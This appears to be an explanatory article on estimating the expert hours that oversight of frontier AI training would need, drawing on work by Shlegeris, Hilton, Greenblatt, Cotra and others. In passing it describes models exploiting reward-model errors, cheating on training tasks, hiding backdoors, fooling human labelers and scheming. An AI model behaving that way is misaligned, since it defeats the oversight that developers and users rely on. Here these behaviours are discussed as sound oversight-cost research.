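# Estimates of the expert hours needed to oversee future frontier AI training

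## What an estimate of expert hours counts

Developers train large language models partly on human judgments. A person picks the better of two answers or scores a single piece of work, and the developer turns many thousands of these judgments into a training signal. Any careful reader can judge a holiday itinerary, but judging a proof, a legal brief or a change to a large code base requires knowing the field. Because experts are scarce and expensive, it matters how many hours of their time it would take to train a much more capable model, especially one whose work is better than that of the people judging it.

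There are few published estimates of the total expert hours needed to oversee future frontier AI training, and they are informal, such as a line of arithmetic in a blog post or a guess in a forum thread. Most of the related literature covers related quantities, such as the price of writing a training task. Some of it makes claims that only an estimate of the total could settle. For example, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* says that all the human labor available would not be enough for robust alignment (alignment means, roughly, that an AI system reliably acts as people intend).

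### Where people enter the training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves and performs tasks. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model without post-training named George W. Bush and then continued with irrelevant facts about governors and plant-breeding treaties, while a post-trained model gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

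Lambert divides post-training into three methods, and people do a different job in each. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. People once wrote most of those answers, but models now write many of them.

The next method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer shows people pairs of outputs, records which one they prefer, and uses these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People read outputs only while the developer is collecting preferences. After that, the reward model can score far more outputs than any workforce could, but its scores only approximate human opinion, and a language model trained too hard against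 them learns to exploit their errors. Each recorded preference carries little information. In some early work, labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developer reduced it to "A" or "B" before training the reward model.

The newest method is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the unit of work as a task made up of a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that scores the attempt. For example, the prompt might ask the model to fix a bug, and the grader might be a set of tests that the fixed program must pass. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and training reinforces what scored well. Nobody has to read the attempts, but people write the tasks, including the graders,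 and revise them to stop the model from cheating, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the same code.

For work without a right answer that a program can check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of scoring criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the output on each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. People have moved from reading outputs to deciding what a good output contains. Lambert sees the same shift in what developers buy. He writes that, besides preferences, human data now goes mainly into prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

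### The formula

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that multiplies a few guessed quantities to find the right order of magnitude, or power of ten. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a ten-page example about deep learning, warns that it would be surprising if its numbers contained no significant mistakes. The right order of magnitude is still often enough here, because it distinguishes a job for a few dozen specialists from one that needs more specialists than a field has.

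For expert hours the calculation is

H = N × t × r × k

where H is the total number of expert hours and the other terms are as follows.

- N is the number of distinct judgments in one round of collection. A judgment, or label, is one human verdict, such as a score or a preference between two outputs.
- t is the time in hours that one expert needs for one reading. If the judgment is a comparison, t covers both outputs.
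- r is the number of readings per judgment. It is above 1 when a second expert checks the first.
- k is the number of rounds. Developers often collect judgments again as the model changes, because verdicts on an old version's outputs are a poorer guide to the new one.

An expert hour is an hour of work by someone qualified in the field of the output, and 2,000 of them make one person-year. Suppose a run needs 100,000 judgments, each takes half an hour, two experts read every output, and the developer collects the judgments once. Then H = 100,000 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years, which is a year's work for a sizeable department. If the developer ran the full-size collection ten times instead, the total would be 500 person-years.

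N often needs a calculation of its own. In reinforcement learning each attempt by the model at one task is an episode, and people judge only some fraction f of the episodes, so N = episodes × f. A run with ten million episodes and a judged share of 1% gives the 100,000 judgments of the example. (How many judgments real runs have used is a matter for evidence, and these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

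The last term can lead to double counting. Lambert describes vendors delivering preference data in weekly batches, over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and says Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. For Llama 2, k should be 1 if N is a published total for all the stages, and 14 only if N is the size of a single stage.

### Hours that are easy to confuse

H counts review hours, the time people spend judging what a model has produced. It leaves out authoring hours, which go into writing the tasks, tests and scoring guides used to judge that output automatically. The two are hard to separate from outside a company, since one company may sell both. Mercor, for example, recruits professionals to work on AI training. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors use scoring guides to grade model-written work such as financial memos and legal briefs, which is review. According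 to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), they sometimes write the scoring guides too, which is authoring.

Review hours rise with every output that people judge, while authoring hours depend on the number of tasks, however often the model attempts each one. For *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can replicate published AI research, two engineers drafted each rubric, or scoring guide, and then revised it with one of the original paper's authors. Each rubric and its supporting notes took many tens of hours on average, and a language model then did the grading. Starting from a model's drafts can shorten the work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours in total correcting and cross-checking rubrics that language models had proposed. Training tasks probably get less attention apiece than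 these benchmark tasks, since Barber and Denain's interviewees said that one usually costs $200 to $2,000.

Developers accept the slow start because a rubric can save expert hours over many attempts. If a rubric takes 40 hours to write and an expert could judge one attempt in half an hour, writing the rubric takes as long as judging 80 attempts. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) take a figure of 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek-R1 and assume that a developer uses each task five times across research and production runs. That makes 320 attempts, which an expert would need 160 hours to judge, compared with 40 hours to write the rubric. Their forecast that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task covers the cost of writing tasks, so using it in the formula for H requires first working out how much judging the tasks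 replace.

Reuse also makes it harder to separate the hours for one run from those for a developer's whole year. If five runs share a task, each accounts for a fifth of the hours spent writing it. Spending figures almost always cover the year. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, so the money would pay for software as well as expert time. It would also cover both experiments and released models.

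Mercor's numbers show how large the resulting error can be. Fortune quotes the company's claim that it pays experts about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour. That is about 23,000 hours a day, or 8.5 million a year if it pays that much every day, which is 85 times the worked example. But the total combines all of Mercor's customers and both kinds of work, and some of the jobs it advertises pay bilingual speakers $10 an hour. The total is an upper limit on what one customer could have bought from Mercor and is little help in estimating the hours for a single run.

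Zhu and Kang face the same difficulty in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They divided the estimated 2024 revenue of the major data-labeling companies by the computing cost of the final training runs of six leading AI developers' models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and got a ratio of about 3.1. The numerator is a year of sales to every customer, including data that nobody ended up using, while the denominator covers only a handful of runs and, as they say in a note, leaves out the research that came before. They may still be right that human data has become a major expense, but their ratio cannot be converted into hours per run.

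Developers also use the same experts to check models after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 groups workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing in one sentence. Preference selection is used for training, while the other two are mainly used to find out what the model does, although a developer may also train on the failures they reveal. OpenAI reports that expert staff and outside testers searched for gaps in the safeguards of GPT-5.6, alongside more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search, and that testing continues during deployment. This kind of checking lasts as long as people use the model. The formula also works for these hours, with N as the number of outputs checked, but an estimate that includes them without saying so will look too high beside one that leaves them out.

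### Oversight as a question of cost

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), gives a reason to measure oversight in hours. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard or too expensive to judge unaided. Discussions of it usually start from a very powerful AI whose actions have properties that no human could understand. Shlegeris thinks a different case is more central, in which a person could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions by investigating it for long enough, but the AI takes so many actions that investigating them all this way would be too expensive.

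In an example from the discussion under his post, an AI agent is told to fix a bug, writes code, runs tests and submits a change. A reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it also opens a security hole. To do that, the reviewer must understand the relevant part of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, and can read the full record of the agent's steps if necessary. The reviewer needs to judge how good this fix is, but doesn't need to know the best possible one. This is feasible for one change, but with a hundred thousand changes it becomes hard to find enough reviewers.

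So a project has to set a review time per action, which determines how subtle a flaw its reviewers will catch. In a single round, each judgment gets H/N hours. The 100,000 hours in the worked example would give 100,000 judgments one hour each, enough for two half-hour readings. The same hours would give ten million judgments 36 seconds each, or a thousand judgments 100 hours each. If a backdoor takes a specialist two days to find, reviewers would miss it in the first two cases and catch it in the third.

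A developer's options among these projects depend on sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each training example or judgment. Shlegeris calls this question extremely important. If large models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels than developers buy today and spend much more on each, a possibility he thinks people often neglect. He had no data to settle the question and asked for research on the tradeoff between label quality and quantity. One reader replied with a paper that found higher sample efficiency in larger reinforcement-learning models, but in a setting with several interacting agents, which differs from training a language model.

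He also distinguishes having too few judgments from getting them too late. Low throughput means that a fixed budget yields fewer labels of the required quality than training needs, while high latency means that enough good labels arrive, but after they are needed. Agents may sit idle while a reviewer decides whether to allow a risky action, and training that updates the model continuously works worse with outdated labels. H measures only the first problem. Fifty experts could supply 100,000 hours in a year, but a vendor would need more than 400 experts working full time to deliver those hours within one six-week contract. According to Lambert, buyers already have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead.

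Shlegeris acknowledges a limit to the argument. Some actions could be so subtle that judging one would cost more than the project's whole budget, and oversight of those actions would be impossible in practice. He expects this to matter less for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, since he does not think they will be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go undetected if the whole budget were spent on checking it, but quite plausible that a reviewer with only the time a real project can spare would miss it. This reassurance weakens the further a model's abilities exceed those of its judges, and t is undefined for an output that no expert can judge.

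## Estimates that start from the number of judgments

The most direct way to estimate expert hours is to guess how many judgments a model will need and multiply by the time each one takes. Researchers can already measure the time per judgment, but the number needed depends on how much a future model will learn from each one, which nobody can observe yet. Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022) lists reasons to expect a small number and reasons to expect a large one, and an exchange with a reader in the comments produced some rough figures in hours.

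### How many judgments a model might need

Hilton, an alignment researcher, uses "alignment data" to mean the human data that teaches a model to behave as people intend. Much of it can come from people with no special qualification, so his question covers more than expert hours. He asked how much data is needed because the answer would change how developers should work. A developer that needs only a little can scrutinize every item and might even consult the public about it, but one that needs a lot has to delegate. It must then choose whom to trust, watch for people who insert errors on purpose, write training materials and run quality checks. Hilton was worried about carelessness as well as difficulty, because even a perfect method for judging hard outputs could end in disaster if the people applying it made ordinary mistakes.

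He expects a small count mainly because larger models learn more from each example, especially after pre-training, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text. The number of judgments needed for a given task should therefore fall over time. Developers may also fine-tune a model in many rounds, with data quality mattering greatly only in the last few. Experts could then handle those rounds and leave the rest to cheaper labelers, so expert hours could fall even if the total number of labels did not.

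Hilton also considers training in which models do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. At the extreme, a model would learn everything about how people evaluate outputs without any labels, and a tiny amount of human data would then teach it to treat the result of that evaluation as its goal. In short, he argues that the instruction "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a model that already understands it. If he is right, N would hardly grow with the number of tasks the model performs.

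Reward, however, provides little information per attempt, because it typically reduces a whole attempt to one number. Hilton notes that models trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Those games are scored automatically. If a person had to score 100 million samples at a minute each, the work would take 1.7 million hours, or about 830 person-years. A pre-trained language model starts far ahead of an untrained one, so it may need far fewer samples, but the number could still be large.

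There may also be a limit to how much a bigger model can improve sample efficiency. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to how a model's errors shrink as its size and training data grow. For models trained from scratch, these formulas have separate terms for size and number of examples, which implies that past some point a bigger model cannot make up for missing examples. Hilton adds that the formulas do not apply to pre-trained models, though he expects these models would still need some minimum amount of data.

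His other reasons for a large count concern trust. Training on model-made data might fail or become unstable, and a developer might prefer human data to model-made data that nobody has examined closely. Explaining the evaluation process to a model could help the model exploit it, and withholding the explanation would not protect the developer for long, since a capable model could work out most of the details. A developer might also feel safer supervising each kind of task directly than relying on one general lesson about intent. Direct supervision would require more information from people as models take on harder and more specialized tasks.

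So N depends partly on how cautious a developer wants to be, as well as on how good its learning algorithms are. The preference for direct supervision probably affects expert hours most, because each new specialty needs its own experts, while a general lesson about following people's intentions might not need any.

### Hundreds of hours or hundreds of thousands

One reader replied that it was reasonable to aim for at most a hundred times as much human data as RLHF used. The reader added that under a few hundred hours of feedback would be a good goal, because it would keep down the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned. The reader expected training to rely heavily on unlabeled data, but admitted that this was only an intuition.

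Hilton shared the intuition about the long run but pointed out that the numbers were inconsistent. RLHF at the time used on the order of thousands of hours of human feedback. A hundred times a middling value of 5,000 hours is 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years, while 300 hours is about two months' work for one person. Hilton thought developers could afford even more than the hundredfold increase if necessary, because they would probably accept an alignment tax of over 1% of training costs.

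None of these figures separates the number of judgments from the time each one takes, so the hundredfold allowance is less generous than it looks. If outputs become so hard to judge that a verdict takes eight hours instead of five minutes, the time per judgment, t, rises by a factor of 96. That uses almost the whole allowance even if the number of judgments stays the same.

Another reader mentioned that Google employs thousands of professional raters to evaluate its search results and trains them to follow a 200-page handbook. Even 1,000 such raters working full time would supply two million hours a year, four times the 500,000 hours. A large company can therefore collect human judgments on this scale, but it cannot train experts such as mathematicians with a handbook.

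Some readers objected to treating alignment as a matter of data, because many models can fit the same training data equally well and some will behave badly in situations the data did not cover. Hilton agreed that good data does not guarantee good behavior in those situations. An estimate of this kind can therefore give the hours needed to collect a set of judgments, but it can't show whether the set is enough, because that depends on how the model generalizes from it.

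### A thousand judgments of ten hours each

Shlegeris developed many of the ideas in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* in conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. In a 2024 forum thread, Greenblatt worked through an example of buying fewer, much more expensive labels. The thread was about Google's Gemini 1.5, which could take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Someone had asked whether it was good or bad news that developers still trained such models with ordinary RLHF. Paying people to read a million tokens from scratch for each judgment seemed too expensive, so perhaps the raters had worked on a narrow set of texts they already knew, and the model's good behavior had carried over to everything else.

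Greenblatt guessed that developers were indeed depending on this carry-over, and thought they could afford to do better. Suppose a model has already had plenty of RLHF on short texts and needs only 1,000 more samples on long ones. With $2 million to spend, the developer can pay $2,000 per sample, which Greenblatt thought might buy ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. The total is

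1,000 judgments × 10 hours = 10,000 hours,

or five person-years. This is close to what Hilton reported for ordinary RLHF two years earlier. The difference is in how the developer spends the time: at five minutes each, 10,000 hours would have paid for 120,000 judgments.

Greenblatt fixed the budget at $2 million, which buys 10,000 hours at his implied rate of $200 an hour, however many samples share them. With 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, each would get one hour instead of ten. The number of samples changes the total only if a good verdict requires ten hours, in which case 10,000 samples would take 100,000 hours and cost $20 million. Greenblatt wrote that thousands of samples might be enough but did the arithmetic with 1,000, so the need could be several times higher even on his own guess. A lower hourly rate would also increase the hours the budget buys. At the average of $86 an hour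 that Mercor says it pays its experts, $2 million buys about 23,000 hours.

Ten hours is also too short to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words and would take 52 hours at four words a second. In that time, an engineer would have to search the text, already know it, or work from a summary. Greenblatt thought that developers spending this much on each label would probably have another language model help work out the reward.

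In a footnote he sketched a version that needs more expert time. The developer trains a reward model on hundreds of thousands of weak labels and 1,000 very good ones. One part of the reward model learns to predict the weak label, and another learns to predict how far the weak label is from the good one, so that the good labels correct the weak ones. If each good label takes a skilled employee five days, 100 employees finish in 50 days. With eight-hour days that is 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 hours, four times the earlier figure. If there were 200,000 weak labels at five minutes each, they would add about 17,000 hours, though people without special expertise could probably supply most of those.

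Both versions assume that a model trained on short texts needs very few additional samples to learn good behavior on long ones. Greenblatt called this plausible but said he knew of no interesting experiments on it, and he doubted that any developer had started labeling with this much effort. He also warned that relying on good behavior to carry over from short texts to long ones would cause big problems if a model were scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals).

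The person who started the thread had quoted someone with experience of early RLHF work on Gemini, who said that larger models exploited the reward model more and that developers had to keep collecting preferences and retraining it. If that is typical, k is well above 1, and ten rounds of Greenblatt's 1,000 judgments would take 100,000 hours. Greenblatt was skeptical. He argued that the reward model is as large as the model it scores, so scaling both up should not make exploitation worse, and he put more trust in an earlier paper by Leo Gao that contradicted the Gemini account. But he accepted that larger models would probably get better at fooling the human labelers. That would raise t or r, since labelers would need to read for longer or get second opinions to catch the deception.

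A different reply in the thread implied far fewer review hours, because another chatbot could produce the preferences by following written instructions. People would write the instructions and spot-check the results. The developer would still need experts, but they would spend many of their hours writing instructions.

Greenblatt's estimate also covers only one skill, handling long inputs, and one kind of expert. If a developer needed a similar collection for each of 20 specialties, the 10,000 hours would become 200,000. Some specialties might need fewer samples because of what the model had learned in others, but that again depends on how far good behavior carries over.

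### If a person closed every feedback loop

One of Hilton's readers asked what an episode of alignment training would look like. For instance, a person might rate a plan the AI had written, or the AI might learn from a record of someone running an organization. Hilton's best guess was that the AI would perform some task and people would choose its reward. That does not specify how long the task would last, and therefore how much a person might have to follow before judging it.

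A forecast of computing needs provides an extreme case. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The main part of the model uses the human brain as a guide to the size of the AI and then multiplies three quantities:

training computation = F × L × D

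- F is the computation the AI performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second.
- L is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- D is the number of data points, each lasting one horizon. It grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

The effective horizon length is roughly the length of a feedback loop. Cotra defines it as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) quotes this definition in full. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while feedback for one that runs a company might take years. Noisy feedback and rare but important situations also lengthen the horizon.

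Rohin Shah summarized the forecast in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* and arrived at about 10 trillion data points for a model with 300 trillion parameters. Dividing Cotra's median figures for computation by the corresponding values of F and L gives roughly 30 trillion to 300 trillion. If a person has to follow every feedback loop from start to finish and judge the result, D is the number of judgments and L is the time for each one, and even the lowest of these counts gives an absurd total number of hours.

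Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons. The short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, and 10 trillion judgments of that length take about 89 billion hours, or 44 million person-years. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, which raises the total to 88 trillion hours, or more than five years of full-time work for eight billion people. The long horizon has a median of about a year, roughly a thousand times the medium one.

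Cotra did not offer any of this as an estimate of oversight. Her formula counts the data that a computer processes, whatever the source of the feedback. In a footnote about the longest horizons, she says that people would supply only "a tiny proportion" of the data. Developers would have to run the model much faster than real time because training would otherwise take too long. Some systems had already trained on more experience than anyone could watch. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Watching all of it would take 3.5 billion hours, but nobody had to judge the games because the rules determined the winner.

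People could save time by judging only the results. In one of Cotra's examples, a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, perhaps in a few hours of real time, and a person then gives feedback on the outcome. If giving that feedback took ten hours, the time per judgment would be far shorter than the horizon. But judging 10 trillion results at ten hours each would still take 100 trillion hours. To reach Greenblatt's 10,000 hours, people could judge only one result in ten billion, so almost all the savings have to come from reducing the judged share, f.

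Cotra describes how a few judgments may be enough to train the reward model if predicting human approval takes a much smaller model than earning it does. In the formula, data needs grow with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8. A reward model a million times smaller than the main model would then need about 63,000 times less data, or 160 million judgments instead of 10 trillion. That is still 1.6 billion hours at ten hours each, and Greenblatt noted that reward models are in practice the same size as the models they score. A smaller reward model alone therefore does not bring the number close to Greenblatt's 1,000 judgments. His estimate requires pre-training and cheaper feedback to have already taught the model nearly everything, so Hilton's caution about applying scaling laws to pre-trained models is important here.

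Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In one calculation she assumed that some share of the training data teaches the shortest behaviors, the same share of what is left teaches the next shortest, and so on up to behaviors lasting decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times as long, if it is 20%. If people had to follow every loop, the hours would rise by the same factor.

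Later evidence supports the structure of the model more than any particular horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes reinforcement learning experiments in which computing needs grew with model size much as Cotra had assumed, but the multiplier that the horizon represents could vary a lot between environments. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated a different input, the yearly growth in effective computing power. That error affects when a developer could afford such a training run, but it does not change the data points or the length of each loop.

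Taking the length of a task as its horizon probably overstates the time people would need. Someone learning to run a company gets useful feedback every day and doesn't have to wait for the company to succeed or fail. Cotra makes a similar point about human feedback, comparing it to the way adults praise children for doing homework or brushing their teeth, which pay off much later. Experts can judge a step without waiting for the outcome, but only if they know which steps lead to good outcomes.

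The table puts the estimates side by side. The totals for Greenblatt and Cotra assume one reading per judgment and one round of collection.

| Estimate | Judgments | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal proposed by a reader of Hilton's post | Not given | Not given | Under a few hundred |
| RLHF around 2022, according to Hilton | Not given | Not given | Thousands |
| A hundred times as much | Not given | Not given | Hundreds of thousands |
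| Greenblatt, long texts | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Greenblatt, five days per good label | 1,000 | 40 | 40,000, plus weak labels |
| Cotra's short horizon, if a person followed every loop | 10 trillion | 0.009 | 89 billion |
| Cotra's medium horizon, if a person followed every loop | 10 trillion | 8.8 | 88 trillion |

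## Estimates that start from a training budget

Greenblatt's 10,000 hours for long texts came from a sum of money, $2 million. The same calculation works for any budget. If B is the money available for expert work and w is what an hour of it costs the developer, then

H = B / w

and $10 million at $100 an hour buys 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years. The budget and the wage fix the product N × t × r × k, so raising one term means lowering another.

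Budget estimates are easy to make because the press reports companies' spending and job advertisements list hourly pay, while hardly anyone outside a developer knows N or t. But dividing the budget by hourly pay (B/w) gives only the number of hours a developer can afford. The model might need a tenth of that or a hundred times as much, and doubling the budget doubles the estimate even if the model and its outputs stay the same. The estimate is most useful for ruling out plans that are too expensive. If a person followed every feedback loop in Cotra's short-horizon case, the 89 billion hours would cost $8.9 trillion at $100 an hour, which no developer could pay.

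### What an hour costs

The assumed wage can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, but that average includes people who do simple labeling. Mercor's home page lists an average rate of $90 for its own contracts. Recruiters were offering $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

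The wage remains uncertain even when the profession is known. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares advertised pay across platforms, found rates from $24 to $300 an hour in its category for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026.

A developer that hires through a vendor also pays the vendor's margin. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, reports that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At 65%, an expert who earns $90 costs the customer about $138.

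| Cost per hour | Basis | Hours that $10 million buys |
|---:|---|---:|
| $31 | Average pay of an AI trainer | 323,000 |
| $90 | Average contracted rate at Mercor | 111,000 |
| $138 | The same rate plus Mercor's margin | 72,000 |
| $170 | Advertised pay, condensed matter physicist | 59,000 |
| $400 | Advertised pay, attorney | 25,000 |

The calculations that follow use a round cost of $100 an hour, which is somewhat low for experts hired through a vendor.

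### Matching labor to computing cost

A budget estimate needs some reason for the size of the budget. Erdil and colleagues took theirs from the cost of computing. In August 2025 the company xAI charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its Grok 4 model, and they treated this as the true cost of using the same chips for training, since the developer gives up that revenue. Attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, ran to about 20,000 tokens on average. In their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Lengths seemed to be growing fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts at each task, the cost is

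500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task per run,

and using the task five times brings it to $2,400.

They argued that data and computing are complements, so skimping on one wastes the money spent on the other. A developer about to spend $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to pay only $100 for the task itself. They predicted that spending on the two would rise in proportion, and based their forecast of a few thousand dollars per task on that. They did not convert the money into hours. If spending on labor matches spending on computing, $2,400 buys 24 hours per task at $100 an hour. A collection of 100,000 such tasks would then take 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 person-years, nearly all of it authoring.

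The argument doesn't justify assuming that spending on the expert exactly matches a task's lifetime computing cost. It likens cheap tasks to cheap tires on a Ferrari, but good tires still cost far less than the car. Matching also makes the expert's hours depend on factors that have little to do with the expert's work. At the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, the lifetime computing cost is $480, which pays for just under five hours of the expert's time. If the price of tokens halved, the hours would halve too, although the task would be no easier to write.

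In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt gave a lower estimate of the computing cost. He guessed that one long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Spending the same amount on labor at $100 an hour would buy between six minutes and ten hours per task.

The two estimates use roughly the same number of attempts, since the $2,400 covers 320 attempts, which is within Greenblatt's range. They differ on the cost of one attempt, which is $7.50 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by the company Mechanize. When a reader asked about the gap, Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many smaller tasks, that most tasks don't use huge numbers of tokens, and that list prices could easily be three times what computing costs the developer. He accepted that the gap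 is considerably smaller for the hardest software tasks alone.

Whether to value the tokens at list price or at cost depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the chips. List price is correct if the developer could have sold all the tokens at $15 per million. That seems doubtful for the quantities used in training, because the developer would probably have to cut its price to sell that many more.

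Greenblatt also doubted that companies would spend as much on tasks as on computing. He expected them to spend about a tenth as much, because they already have an industrial process for buying more computing and can't expand the supply of good tasks as quickly.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Greenblatt's computing figure was 10 to 100 times too low, assuming that a run has about 100 training steps with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts. A single task would get all 10,000 attempts if the model practiced it at every step, but a run with thousands of tasks would spread its attempts among them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which suggests that Mechanize's figure of 64 attempts per task is about right for a single pass through the tasks.

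### What developers pay for a task

Mechanize builds and sells training tasks, so it had a commercial interest in forecasting that they would become expensive. Its article ends with a job advertisement for engineers to build more of them. Prices from other people in the industry are better evidence, though Mechanize's commercial interest doesn't make its arithmetic wrong.

In January 2026, five months after the forecast, Barber and Denain reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which is 8% to 83% of the $2,400 computing cost. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 2 to 20 hours. One founder had mostly seen prices in this range and thought $20,000 was possible but rare. Prices that high came up for especially complex software tasks.

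These prices fit Greenblatt's view better than Mechanize's. He thought the forecast overstated average spending per task by perhaps ten times or more, which would put the average at a few hundred dollars. The interviews covered tasks that developers buy. The average across all the tasks a model trains on is probably lower, since software can generate simple problems in bulk.

Prices are an imperfect guide to hours, partly because a vendor may sell the same task more than once. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Suppose a vendor sells a task to five developers for $400 each. At about $100 an hour, the $2,000 it collects can pay for close to 20 hours of work on the task, but each buyer's payment covers only four. An estimate based on one buyer's spending would therefore miss most of the work, while counting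 all the hours would credit that buyer with work that others helped to pay for.

The year in Mechanize's forecast ended in August 2026, and no newer survey of task prices seems to be public. A Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), provides some indirect evidence. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail, and managers cut the time allowed for each one from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At Mercor's average rate, that would reduce the pay per request from $720 to $315. With the vendor's margin, the customer's price would fall from about $1,100 to about $485. Both prices are within the January range, and Mechanize had forecast a rise rather than a fall. This was only one project, though, and other people would have reviewed the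 work before delivery, which adds to the cost.

### A billion dollars of training tasks

Greenblatt's other calculation in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* began with a company's total spending. He guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and it seemed reasonable to him that a developer might put a twentieth of its spending into training environments. For OpenAI that would be $1.5 billion, so a budget of $1 billion was well within reach. It would buy

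- 10 million environments at $100 each,
- 1 million at $1,000 each, or
- 100,000 at $10,000 each.

Greenblatt equated $100 with an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, each option takes 10 million hours, or 5,000 person-years. The options differ only in whether each environment gets one hour of work or a hundred.

His guess about OpenAI was close. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures, obtained by the Financial Times, that put research and development at roughly $19 billion of the $34 billion total. A twentieth of the total is $1.7 billion, and a twentieth of the research and development spending is about $950 million.

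The share is harder to check. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments, which suggests that Greenblatt had the right order of magnitude. Barber and Denain compare that sum with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The ratio is about 1 to 19, although it compares two different companies and the computing covers much more than reinforcement learning. It gives little support to the idea that labor and computing will get equal shares.

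Ten million hours overstates the expert time, because some of the money pays for software. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, vendors hire overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, sell the copies for about $20,000 each, and have sold hundreds of them to OpenAI. Three hundred would cost $6 million. A faithful copy of a complicated product costs far more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of Slack. Building either kind takes programming skill but no knowledge of the profession whose work the model will practice there.

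A developer might also struggle to spend the money well. Greenblatt expected people to make environments in batches of similar ones, and he guessed that engineers would need a few days to create a good new class of environments. At 24 hours per class, 10 million hours would yield more than 400,000 classes. The vendors in Barber and Denain's interviews were short of people to manage that kind of work. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. Under those conditions, a larger budget might raise prices or lower quality before it bought many more useful hours.

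### Putting a price on each sample

Zhu and Kang worked from a number of samples to a sum of money, which a wage can turn back into hours. One of their examples is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company MiniMax trained by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, with about $500,000 of computing. At $100 per sample the data would cost

140,000 × $100 = $14 million,

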